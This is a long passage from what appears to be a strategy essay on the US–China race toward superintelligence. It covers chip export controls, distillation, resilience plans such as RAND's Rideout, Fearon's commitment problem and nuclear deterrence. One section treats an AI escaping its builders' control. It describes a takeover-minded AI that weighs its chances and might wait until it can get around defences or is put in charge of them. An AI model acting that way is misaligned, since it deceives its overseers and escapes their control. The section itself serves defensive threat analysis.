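Most efforts to withhold compute concern one powerful rival. Sytsma's counterproliferation model for RAND covers cases where many actors could want the same capability and the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Each actor has a reason to acquire the capability once doing so costs less than the capability is worth to them. Governments tolerate access for some actors and have to stop the rest.

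Suppose 100 actors value a capability at $10 million, $20 million, and so on up to $1 billion, and governments will tolerate 10 of them having it. If it costs $900 million, 11 actors would want to acquire it, so governments have to stop one. If the cost then halves every year, governments have to stop 46 actors after one year and 68 after two to enforce the same limit.

Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the cost of acquisition. In this example, controls that double the cost for everyone delay each of these figures by exactly one year. If costs instead fell by two-thirds every year, controls that raised them tenfold would cause a delay of 2.1 years, the same as in the effective-compute example. Sytsma likewise concludes that such tools delay a capability for a limited time and may not contain it permanently.

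The controls mainly change the decisions of actors for whom the capability is barely worth its cost. A great power that expects superintelligence to determine its future values the capability far above its cost. Doubling the price of chips would probably not persuade China to give up a dash for superintelligence, although a physical shortage might prevent it from completing one. The model therefore fits smaller states, companies and criminal groups better than the rivalry between the United States and China. It still matters to that rivalry, because two great powers that agreed to restrain themselves would eventually have to restrain everyone else.

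*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how efficiency gains undermine enforcement. If governments restrict training runs above a certain size, they have to keep lowering the limit as smaller runs become dangerous. Eventually a dangerous run can be done on a small group of chips that nobody monitors. Suppose a run takes 100,000 chips today. A single chip could do the same work after about ten and a half years if efficiency tripled every year, or after less than three years if it grew 60-fold every year. Neither rate will necessarily last that long, but how long chip controls stay useful depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, which experts disagree about.

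Governments can delay the point at which enforcement fails by using methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, as Sytsma recommends. Inspecting the few factories that make advanced chips, for example, costs about the same however many buyers there are, while monitoring every data centre costs more with each new one. Sytsma would use the time gained to build safeguards and defences against the harms the capability could cause.

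### How far Chinese models trailed

The gap between American and Chinese models gives some idea of what the controls have achieved. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. In its data through December 2025, the top model has always been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7.

The estimates for 2026 mostly fall within that range:

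- In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on important tests.
- In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
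- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying.

These figures don't show a steady trend. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which compares open and closed models, suggests why. A leading laboratory makes an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering, and jumps ahead. Others then work out how it was done and close the gap until the next advance. The gap can look alarming or reassuring depending on when in this cycle it is measured. Comparisons of public models also leave out anything laboratories have built but not released.

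Chinese developers' seven-month lag is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year, which would put a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute a year behind. A seven-month lag corresponds to only about a fourfold gap. The comparison is rough because other Chinese companies may have more compute than those two, but it suggests that something besides shared progress has been helping Chinese developers.

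### What narrowed the gap

The most likely explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or small pieces of text, from Claude. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a trailing developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

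Distillation has limits that matter for a dash. It works less well as the copy gets smaller. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 percent, while a larger distilled model scored 73 percent and a very small one 29 percent. Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can bring a country close to the frontier but not past it on its own. American companies could make distillation less effective by keeping their best models to themselves or selected customers. This would be another form of denial, but companies that rely on selling access would lose revenue.

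Chinese developers can also copy methods. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, the first reasoning model, and came close to matching it within months. That is much faster than the 2.1 years in the worked example. The figure for o1 is speculative, and distillation may also have helped DeepSeek. But the case shows that a single discovery can save a laggard more time than a year of ordinary progress, once the laggard knows the discovery is possible.

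The contributions of smuggled and rented chips are harder to estimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes both as ways Chinese developers make up for a "large and growing deficit in computing power." The November rule on data centres is partly an attempt to stop the renting. China's own chips have contributed the least so far. Ho expects controls and slow domestic production to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, but is much less sure about what happens after that. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

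The record is reasonable evidence that withholding chips helps preserve a lead, but poor evidence that the controls would deter a dash. A Chinese leader who sees Chinese models a few months behind despite using far less compute could reasonably expect a concentrated national effort to do better. If an intelligence recursion would make even a lead of a few months decisive, falling slightly further behind might make that leader more anxious to start a dash.

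### If AI systems do the research

Automated research could weaken chip controls by making algorithms improve much faster. AI systems that find a more efficient method could run more copies of themselves on the same chips, and those copies could look for the next improvement. Progress would accelerate if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency would then come faster than the last, and a country could make enormous progress without buying another chip. Existing estimates of the returns to research fall both above and below this threshold.

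Newer estimates of algorithmic progress give reasons both to expect acceleration and to doubt it. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, past research was more productive than economists assumed, which makes acceleration more likely. But if much of the gain came from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale, research alone produced less of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise argues that without the growth in compute, the apparent stream of past improvements would have been much smaller. Ho expects compute shortages to slow progress considerably, and gives about a 15 percent chance to efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a year after AI automates research.

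Hardware would also determine how many AI systems a country could run as researchers. AI companies already spend most of their compute on experiments, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips could run about a tenth as many AI researchers and test fewer of their ideas. Its rival's lead might then grow even if the difference in hardware stayed the same.

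That advantage could be smaller than it sounds. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and recombining their results could limit how fast the research advances. If ten times as many researchers made progress only about three times as fast, the country with fewer chips would lose less from the shortage.

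The outcome would also depend on whether discoveries stay secret. If they leaked, a laggard could use them on its own chips and cross fixed thresholds within weeks or months of the leader. If they stayed secret, the leader would also have more efficient algorithms, and a tenfold lead in hardware could become a far larger lead in effective compute. A government that relied on chip controls during a recursion would therefore have to guard its laboratories' methods as closely as its chips, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may take such protection as the sign of a dash.

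## Making AI dominance worth less through defence and resilience

If chip controls fail and a rival builds superintelligence, other states can still limit what the rival gains. A country whose power grid recovers quickly from cyberattacks is harder to blackmail, and one that can counter new weapons is harder to conquer. These defences deny the payoff by lowering the value of a successful dash, which raises *r* in the earlier model, whereas sabotage and chip controls lower the chance that a dash succeeds.

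Some models of the race don't allow for such defences. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state to build an AGI it can control will dominate the other in every field, so coming second is worth almost nothing. Because the loser can't retaliate, waiting protects nobody, and in the model even the prospect of a terrible disaster doesn't make a state wait longer. Denial of the payoff would weaken the assumption behind this result, because a state that can keep more after finishing second loses less by waiting.

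In the earlier example, a dash has a 60 percent chance of success, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 10. Defences alone deter it only if they remove more than 83 percent of the prize, and foreign defences can't remove all of it. If 20 of the 100 comes from better medicines and faster growth at home, the dash still has an expected value of 2 after other countries have removed the other 80. But the state could get many of those domestic benefits by developing AI more slowly. Other countries have little reason to fear these benefits and need only remove the winner's power over them.

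### Cyberattacks, disease and manipulation

A state with superintelligence might shut down a rival's electricity or banks, or win concessions by threatening to. Hardened networks would take away much of that leverage. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) argues that complete protection is infeasible because so many systems are now connected, so defenders also have to keep essential services running during an attack and recover quickly. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep older or manual ways of working that don't depend on AI. Engineers can patch a known flaw in days or weeks, but giving a whole country's utilities working fallbacks, and staff who can use them, would probably take years.

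Protection against engineered disease reduces a different kind of leverage. A state that had secretly vaccinated its own population could threaten others with a pandemic, but the threat would be much weaker against a country that could detect an outbreak early and protect its people. Governments can stockpile masks within months, but vaccines take longer. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited longer for doses. The United States and China could build some of these defences together, since both fear terrorists with biological weapons. Mazarr suggests that they coordinate on this danger.

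Superintelligence might also let a state get its way by deceiving another country's voters, officials or engineers. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* points out that technical defences do little against attacks on people's trust and attention. Jackson would encourage people to check important AI outputs with someone they trust, and to report AI misbehaviour through a public channel modelled on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism. A ministry could start confirming urgent orders through a second channel within weeks, but public habits take years to change. Nobody knows how well either would work against a system far more persuasive than any human.

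### Military countermeasures

Rivals most fear that AI dominance would produce a weapon they can't resist. Countermeasures would remove that advantage, but they are usually the slowest defence to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), an analysis from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of America's new Columbia-class missile submarine. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. The class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science considerably, a rival might find ways to defeat such systems faster than the United States can modify them.

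Falling costs could make the problem worse. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then build weapons on a large scale while weaker countries struggled to produce countermeasures in time.

The leader also faces delays. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* notes that armed forces take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months means little to them. Even with a "wonder weapon", military power would still be limited in what it can achieve politically, according to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. For example, an army might win every battle and still be unable to govern the country it has defeated.

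Defenders could also use AI to build defences faster. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that once AI makes new defensive systems quick to produce, the countries that benefit will be those that already have the concepts and plans. Planning is cheap and can start now. But it helps only a country whose AI is good enough to carry out the plans, so its value to a country that is behind depends on how fast that country can catch up.

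### Catching up by imitation or theft

If rivals can imitate the winner, it has superintelligence to itself for less time. Suppose the prize of 100 comes from five years of sole possession, worth 20 a year. If others catch up after one year, the winner gets 20 and the dash is worth 2. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's data. If others catch up that quickly, the winner gets about 12 and the dash is no longer worth making.

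That result depends on the gains arriving evenly over time. If an intelligence recursion delivered half the prize in the first three months, the dash would be worth at least 20, even if others caught up the next day.

Theft could be quicker still, because a trained model is a set of files. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though advances in cyber defence might change this. The thief would still need chips to run the model. If it had far fewer chips than the leader, it might run enough copies to check its own software but too few to keep up in research.

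Imitation mostly helps whoever is behind, so the United States can't count on it to contain a trailing China. It is instead trying to prevent imitation through export controls and a crackdown on copying. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the opposite. In its Plan A, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. No one then has a secret lead to exploit, though the plan also relies on countries being able to destroy each other's compute. Open research also has a serious drawback, because terrorists can read it.

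### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

The fullest American plan built on this kind of denial comes from Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to come through the transition to AGI safely whatever course it takes, and to keep as many options as possible for afterwards. The strategy doesn't try to win the race or slow it down. It has two main parts:

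- The United States makes its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would do less to disrupt its progress.
- It develops ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled military capabilities as they appear, before they can encourage aggression.

Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They think the main danger is the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique, credits them with recognising that this expectation could cause sabotage or preventive war even if it is wrong.

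According to the critique, an American sprint to AGI makes sense only if five things are true: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and American society copes with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but if each independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17 percent.

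To carry out the strategy, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, coordinated through the existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The intelligence centre would try to detect dangerous uses of AI early enough for the United States to prepare countermeasures. The critique argues that this is contradictory, because the strategy rejects MAIM partly on the grounds that states can't reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI. This objection can reasonably be answered for physical weapons, since spies and satellites can observe tests of a new missile even if nobody can judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, but a cyber weapon may give no such warning.

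According to the critique, new agencies also probably would not speed anything up, since they often bring procurement delays and disputes over responsibilities. That is a problem for a strategy that depends on answering new weapons quickly.

Rideout is meant to deter the use of advanced AI for aggression, and would discourage a dash only indirectly. If the Chinese government expected the United States to counter any weapons China developed with AGI, it would have less reason to hurry, though it might still want AGI for its economy.

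### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines similar defences with promises of restraint. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

1. *Restraint and reassurance.* The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States also avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others.
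2. *Intelligence and awareness.* The United States learns as much as it can about AI in China and elsewhere, watches for misuse and loss of control, and improves its ability to trace attacks.
3. *Continued investment.* It develops and applies AI fast enough to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. *Resilience.* It protects its AI industry and prepares the whole of society, with stronger infrastructure, much better cybersecurity, public training, disaster recovery and work on controlling AI.

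Mazarr considers resilience the most important of the four. He concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but thinks promises could be a basis for further measures.

The plan depends on the same prediction that led Mazarr to question MAIM, which is that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to produce proportionate results. Scientists would still have to test discoveries and factories to make products, so many advances would take years to become real power. He also expects developers to need several new approaches to AI, which would make progress even more uneven. The main danger would then be a growing series of separate threats, such as a new pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, which governments can prepare for.

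The third element is in tension with the first. If both countries invest enough to be sure of not falling behind, each will see the other speeding up and may trust its promises of restraint less. Mazarr's gradual timetable makes this less dangerous, because neither country would lose everything by trailing for a few months.

### How a later adopter could overtake the leader

Jackson gives a different reason why winning the race might be worth less than it seems. The benefits of advanced AI would arrive over many years, and accidents, misuse and social disruption would offset some of them. He borrows the image of a marathon from RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which treats AI competition as a long contest over who spreads the technology through the economy. On this view, the first country to develop advanced AI would still have that contest ahead of it.

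Jackson expects accidents to be common because companies are adding unpredictable AI agents to systems that are already complicated and closely linked. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

He describes four scenarios, comparing AI incidents to fires. In the first, small fires cost far less than AI brings in. In the second, larger fires cancel most of the benefit. In the third, wildfires cost slightly more than AI is worth, and in the fourth, a firestorm costs much more. For the two middle scenarios, he shows how a runner-up with just 5 percent lower costs can overtake the winner.

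The table uses invented figures and applies the same 5 percent to all four scenarios. AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up gets AI one year late.

| Scenario | Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net gain | Runner-up's net gain | When the runner-up is ahead in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 81 years |
| 2. Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 3 years |
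| 3. Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.15 | From the start |
| 4. Significant net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | From the start |

A small advantage in resilience therefore matters a great deal when accidents cost nearly as much as AI brings in, and hardly at all when they cost little. In the last two rows, the runner-up is ahead from the start because the winner loses money in its first year. This probably overstates the runner-up's position, because Jackson expects incidents in these scenarios to spread across borders. Countries without advanced AI would then suffer from other countries' accidents with no benefits to offset them.

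Late adopters have other advantages. They can learn from the leader's mistakes, buy more mature technology, and avoid the debts of a development race in which American investment alone already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the leader can also invest in resilience, and might use its better AI to do so. The comparison also assumes that the two countries compete peacefully for years. It is a good reason not to race for economic gain, but would do little to reassure a government that expects the winner to disarm it within the first month.

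### Why defences are easier to use than threats of sabotage

A state can prepare for pandemics and power cuts without deciding which AI research is intolerable or finding out how far its rival has progressed. It doesn't have to attack anyone, so it runs no risk of bombing a harmless data centre by mistake. If deterrence fails, the defences still protect it, whereas a state that relied on threatening sabotage must attack or give in. The defences also work against criminals and accidents, so the money isn't wasted if no rival ever tries to gain dominance through AI.

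Uncertainty about how the next stage of AI will unfold strengthens the case for defence and resilience. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy called Freedom of Action, which recommends spending now to keep options open because of this uncertainty. Its measures include preparing society for disruption, teaching people about AI and writing emergency plans.

Defences can also make the state that builds them less inclined to dash. The frightened state in the earlier example valued abstaining at −30 and a dash that was certain to be sabotaged at −10, so it dashed. If its own defences removed more than two-thirds of the harm it feared, abstaining would become the better choice. The United States and China might therefore each gain if the other became harder to dominate.

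Most of these measures threaten nobody, but a missile shield could weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. According to the unsigned critique of Rideout, China might also see American hardening and dispersal as a sign that the United States expects a confrontation. Rivals would find it much harder to misread vaccines and backup generators that way.

### What defences cost and where they leave gaps

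The critique says Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout a "relatively low-cost strategy" and finds little support for this. Hardened buildings, spare equipment and new agencies cost money years before anyone knows whether they were needed. They also take engineers away from AI research during a race. But Rideout's cost should be compared with the cost of other ways to stay safe, and a sprint costs far more than most backup systems.

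Private companies own much of what needs protecting, and they may spend too little on protecting it. Jackson recalls that in the years after the September 2001 attacks, people worried that a business might see no point in protecting itself if an unprotected neighbour could still bring it down. The same reasoning applies to companies with connected networks. Governments can respond with regulation or shared standards, but these take time to agree on.

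Even generous spending leaves gaps, and an attacker can choose among them. Suppose a winner could dominate its rival in any of five ways, and the defence against each has a 90 percent chance of holding. If the chances are independent, all five hold only 59 percent of the time, well short of the 83 percent needed to deter the dash in the example. To reach 83 percent, each defence would have to hold about 96 percent of the time. A superintelligence would probably also be good at finding the weakest defence.

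This calculation is too pessimistic where a single breach does limited damage. For example, a winner that shuts down a country's banks for a week has not conquered that country. Rapid recovery therefore matters as much as keeping attackers out, because it turns a possible defeat into a temporary loss.

### If AI improves too suddenly

A sudden leap in AI capability is the greatest danger to this approach. According to the critique, if AI improved itself at machine speed, getting through the transition might only postpone a country's irrelevance. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could force one or both countries to face the possibility of strategic defeat. He thinks this is unlikely, but in October 2026 Rendall and co-authors described early signs of AI speeding up its own development, which make it unsafe to plan on his timetable alone.

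A leap in AI capability would threaten some defences sooner than others. Malicious software and persuasive messages could reach their targets within hours, so the defences against them have to be in place beforehand. New weapons need factories, materials and trained operators, which gives the defender some time to respond. By that reasoning, a government that fears a leap should first spend on cybersecurity, fallbacks for essential services and ways to confirm that orders are authentic, rather than on new submarines, which would probably arrive too late even if work began today.

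### If the rival doubts the defences

Defences deter a rival only if it believes they will work. Suppose they would remove 90 percent of the prize from a dash for AI dominance, but the rival thinks they would remove only half. It expects a gain of 20 and goes ahead, although the dash is actually worth −4. The defender survives, but may first have to fight a rival that thought it would win easily.

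This mistake is quite likely, because nobody can test a defence against a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Leaders who think of AI as a weapon that can overcome anything will discount any defences they see. Overstating the defences can also backfire if the rival finds a weakness. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the general difficulty for AI deterrence as the need to "signal resolve without exposing vulnerability."

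Exercises can demonstrate some resilience. If a city keeps its hospitals and water supply running during a planned two-day network shutdown, foreign observers can see that it copes without learning which software flaws remain. Secret sabotage tools are much harder to display in this way. But an exercise shows only that the city can cope with the failure its planners chose.

### If an AI escapes its builder's control

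Many of these defences would work the same way against an AI that had escaped its builders. Backup water systems and rapid vaccine production help no matter who or what caused the emergency, and they can be used before anyone identifies the culprit. Sabotaging a foreign government's project, by contrast, would come too late once the AI had left its data centre.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes two further benefits of resilience. It makes a takeover harder for a hostile AI to plan, which might discourage an AI that weighs its chances. It also makes it easier for governments to use drastic containment measures. A government may hesitate to cut power or communications across a region if people would die as a result, especially in a cold winter. If homes and hospitals can manage without them for a while, the government is more likely to cut them in time, and an AI has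 more reason to expect this.

Deterrence applies only to an AI that deliberately opposes humans and understands the risk it runs, so it doesn't prevent accidents. A sufficiently capable AI might also wait to act until it found a way around the defences or until people put it in charge of running them.

Response plans can help if an AI escapes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends regular joint exercises between government and AI companies, reviews after each incident, and cooperation on emergency response even with adversaries. The United States and China have a common interest here, unlike in most of their rivalry, because an escaped AI could harm both.

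Denying the payoff doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, however, and may slightly encourage it, because better protection against a disaster makes risking one less frightening. In the earlier example, a 15 percent chance of losing control, with harm as large as the prize, cut the value of a dash from 50 to 32. If the dashing state's own resilience halved that harm, the value would rise to 36.5.

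## Threatening punishment after the rival has succeeded

A state that can't stop a rival's dash to superintelligence or remove most of the value of winning can still threaten to punish the winner. China might warn that it will attack American cities or power stations if an American laboratory builds superintelligence. To do this, China wouldn't have to break into the laboratory or predict when the project will finish. Nuclear threats deter because a country can usually still retaliate after it is attacked, but a state whose rival has just built superintelligence may be about to lose that ability.

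### How success weakens the threat

Suppose the American project succeeds and Chinese leaders have to decide whether to do what they threatened. Four changes may have weakened their position:

1. *The United States may be able to disarm China or block its attack.* Its AI might locate Chinese missile launchers, break into the networks that carry launch orders, or design better interceptors.
2. *It can threaten something worse in return.* China already risked nuclear retaliation, and the United States may now have new ways to hurt it.
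3. *It has gained enough to absorb the cost.* A loss that would have outweighed the expected benefits of an uncertain project may look bearable to a country that already has the prize.
4. *Punishment can't undo the success.* Bombing a city doesn't make American engineers forget what they learned, and copies of the trained model may be in many places.

The first and third changes reduce China's capability (the harm it can still do relative to what its rival has won), and the second and fourth reduce its willingness to do that harm.

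China's leaders may lose the will to carry out their threat before they lose the capability. On the day the project finishes, the United States has the same missiles and defences as the day before, so China could still destroy American cities. But a country that retaliates in a nuclear war has already lost much of what it wanted to protect. China would be starting the war with its own cities intact, and its leaders would be risking everything over something that hasn't yet hurt them. They might regain the will months later, if the United States began to use its new power against them, but by then China might have lost the capability.

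### Why a promise of restraint may not help

The United States could try to reassure China by promising beforehand not to abuse its lead. The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why both sides may see such a promise as worthless. Two states that hide their strength, such as their sabotage tools, may fail to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Even if they find one, they face what Fearon calls a commitment problem, because no higher authority can make them keep it.

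Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them and give the winner the rest. The state that is behind in AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance once its rival has superintelligence. If it fights now, it can expect 48 a year. If it waits, its rival can demand 72, the amount the rival would then expect from a war, leaving 28 for the state that is behind.

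An even split would give each state 50 a year. Both would prefer that to war today, from which the leader expects only 32. But the leader will be able to get 72 once it is stronger, so it can't convincingly promise to keep to 50. Even if it handed over the whole 100 in the first year, the other state would be worse off by the fourth year than if it had fought. The other state is therefore tempted to attack before the leader grows stronger.

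In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it expects no later attack. Each state understands the other's motives perfectly, and the problem comes from the leading state's future opportunity. A well-meaning American president therefore could not remove it by explaining those intentions to Beijing.

Germany before the First World War is Fearon's main illustration. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power and what it would let Russia do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but everyone could see that it would have less reason to keep the promise as it grew stronger. Fearon doesn't claim that this problem caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline mainly made them more willing to risk war.

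Robert Powell later worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found one mechanism behind revolutions, civil wars and wars between states, which is a large and rapid change in relative power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that states that care a great deal about the future will fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.4 and the declining state attacks.

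If war would destroy half or more of the benefits, no shift in power is large enough to meet this condition. Fear of nuclear war can therefore discourage an early attack as well as a late one. If the fighting would destroy only 5 percent of the benefits, a shift of just over 5 percentage points is enough. A frightened state therefore has more reason to try sabotage than invasion, provided it thinks sabotage would settle the dispute without starting a larger war.

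Speed matters too, because Powell's condition applies to the change from one round of bargaining to the next. A superintelligence that overturned the military balance in months would be more likely to meet that condition than one whose effects took decades. Powell also shows that an advantage to striking first has the same effect as a shift in power, because a state that keeps talking risks letting its rival strike first.

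The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. Fearon's model also suggests two ways to avoid such a war. The rising state can give away or limit some sources of its new strength, which for AI might mean sharing models or computing power before its lead becomes decisive. Or the declining state can bind itself to fight later if the stronger state demands too much. Its bargaining position then wouldn't collapse, so it wouldn't need to attack early. A believable threat of punishment after success would therefore discourage the winner and also remove much of the loser's reason to attack the project beforehand.

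### The finisher's veto

Threats of sabotage can also expire because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could become able to block the attack. A government that had relied on sabotage and missed its chance would then have to fall back on punishment just as its rival became harder to punish.

The veto gives the dashing state reason to hide its progress and finish quickly, and it gives the threatening state reason to act early, on weaker evidence. The threatening state might not spot the critical threshold in time, a possibility that Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also raises, and it could then lose its chance to act without knowing it.

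But the veto may not take effect all at once. A superintelligence might block a cyberattack within hours by finding the intruders and repairing the software, but a data centre is as easy to hit with a missile the day after training ends as the day before, unless the AI can disable the missile or the people who would launch it. And if superintelligence arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects, there may be no single point at which the rival gains a veto.

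### Weapons that might end nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways a state could take this ability away from a rival. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks the rival's leaders use to order a launch. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires back.

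Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence might give a state one of two levels of superiority over its rivals. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others in most contests, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. It might, for example, have far better drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation and decide its rivals' fate. Sensors might reveal submerged submarines, AI might find every mobile missile launcher, and a new defence might stop the remaining missiles. AI-generated deceptions could also leave a rival's commanders unsure what was happening.

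Hendrycks and co-authors add that some superweapons may be impossible to foresee, since superintelligence would speed up all military research. They compare a country that had the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The weapons they list are possibilities, and they don't show that any would work well enough to make a first strike safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that large numbers of fast autonomous weapons could knock out command centres and nuclear forces before anyone could respond.

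### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

Fearon gave the fullest reply to these fears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He uses "AGI" to mean anything from today's models to superintelligence, and argues that none of these systems is likely to let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

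To disarm such a rival, an attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Even if AI analyses the sensor data very well, thousands of pieces of hardware must still work as intended, and nobody can rehearse the real attack. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance that the attack would succeed. The defender can make the attack harder with decoys and other deceptions, which its own AI could help design.

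A cyberattack on command networks might give the attacker time, but the weapons would still exist, so the attacker would then have to destroy them or overthrow the government. Defenders can isolate the most important systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now, and protect radio messages with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

Fearon thinks missile defence is even less promising. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the number of objects a defender has to track. If the defender might hijack a missile's communications, the attacker can program the missile before launch to work without them.

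Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon gives several alternatives:

- Agents could smuggle small devices into a rival's cities and hide them there in advance. Smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs past determined governments, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.
- Submarines or merchant ships could release underwater drones near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.
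- States could hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits.
- If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

North Korea shows how little a country with nuclear weapons may need to deter an invasion. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, and America's thousands of additional warheads haven't given America any noticeable power to make it disarm. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the winner of an AI race conquer a nuclear-armed state.

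He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more. A Chinese government fighting for its survival would probably accept more risk than an American government trying to remove it. A winner that threatens what its rival values most therefore restores the rival's will to punish.

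### What no intelligence could predict

Part of Fearon's argument holds no matter how capable the AI is. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no adversary can know the plan before the order goes out. Predicting the toss might be physically possible, but the adversary lacks the necessary information. Some future events also depend on too many hidden interactions for anyone to forecast them precisely. Fearon compares them to next week's lottery numbers.

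Fearon draws on Edward Geist, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* examines whether AI could make a splendid first strike possible. As Fearon describes it, Geist argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find a rival's weapons may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish in time. Geist and Alvin Moon have since described other limits that physics and computational complexity place on superintelligence.

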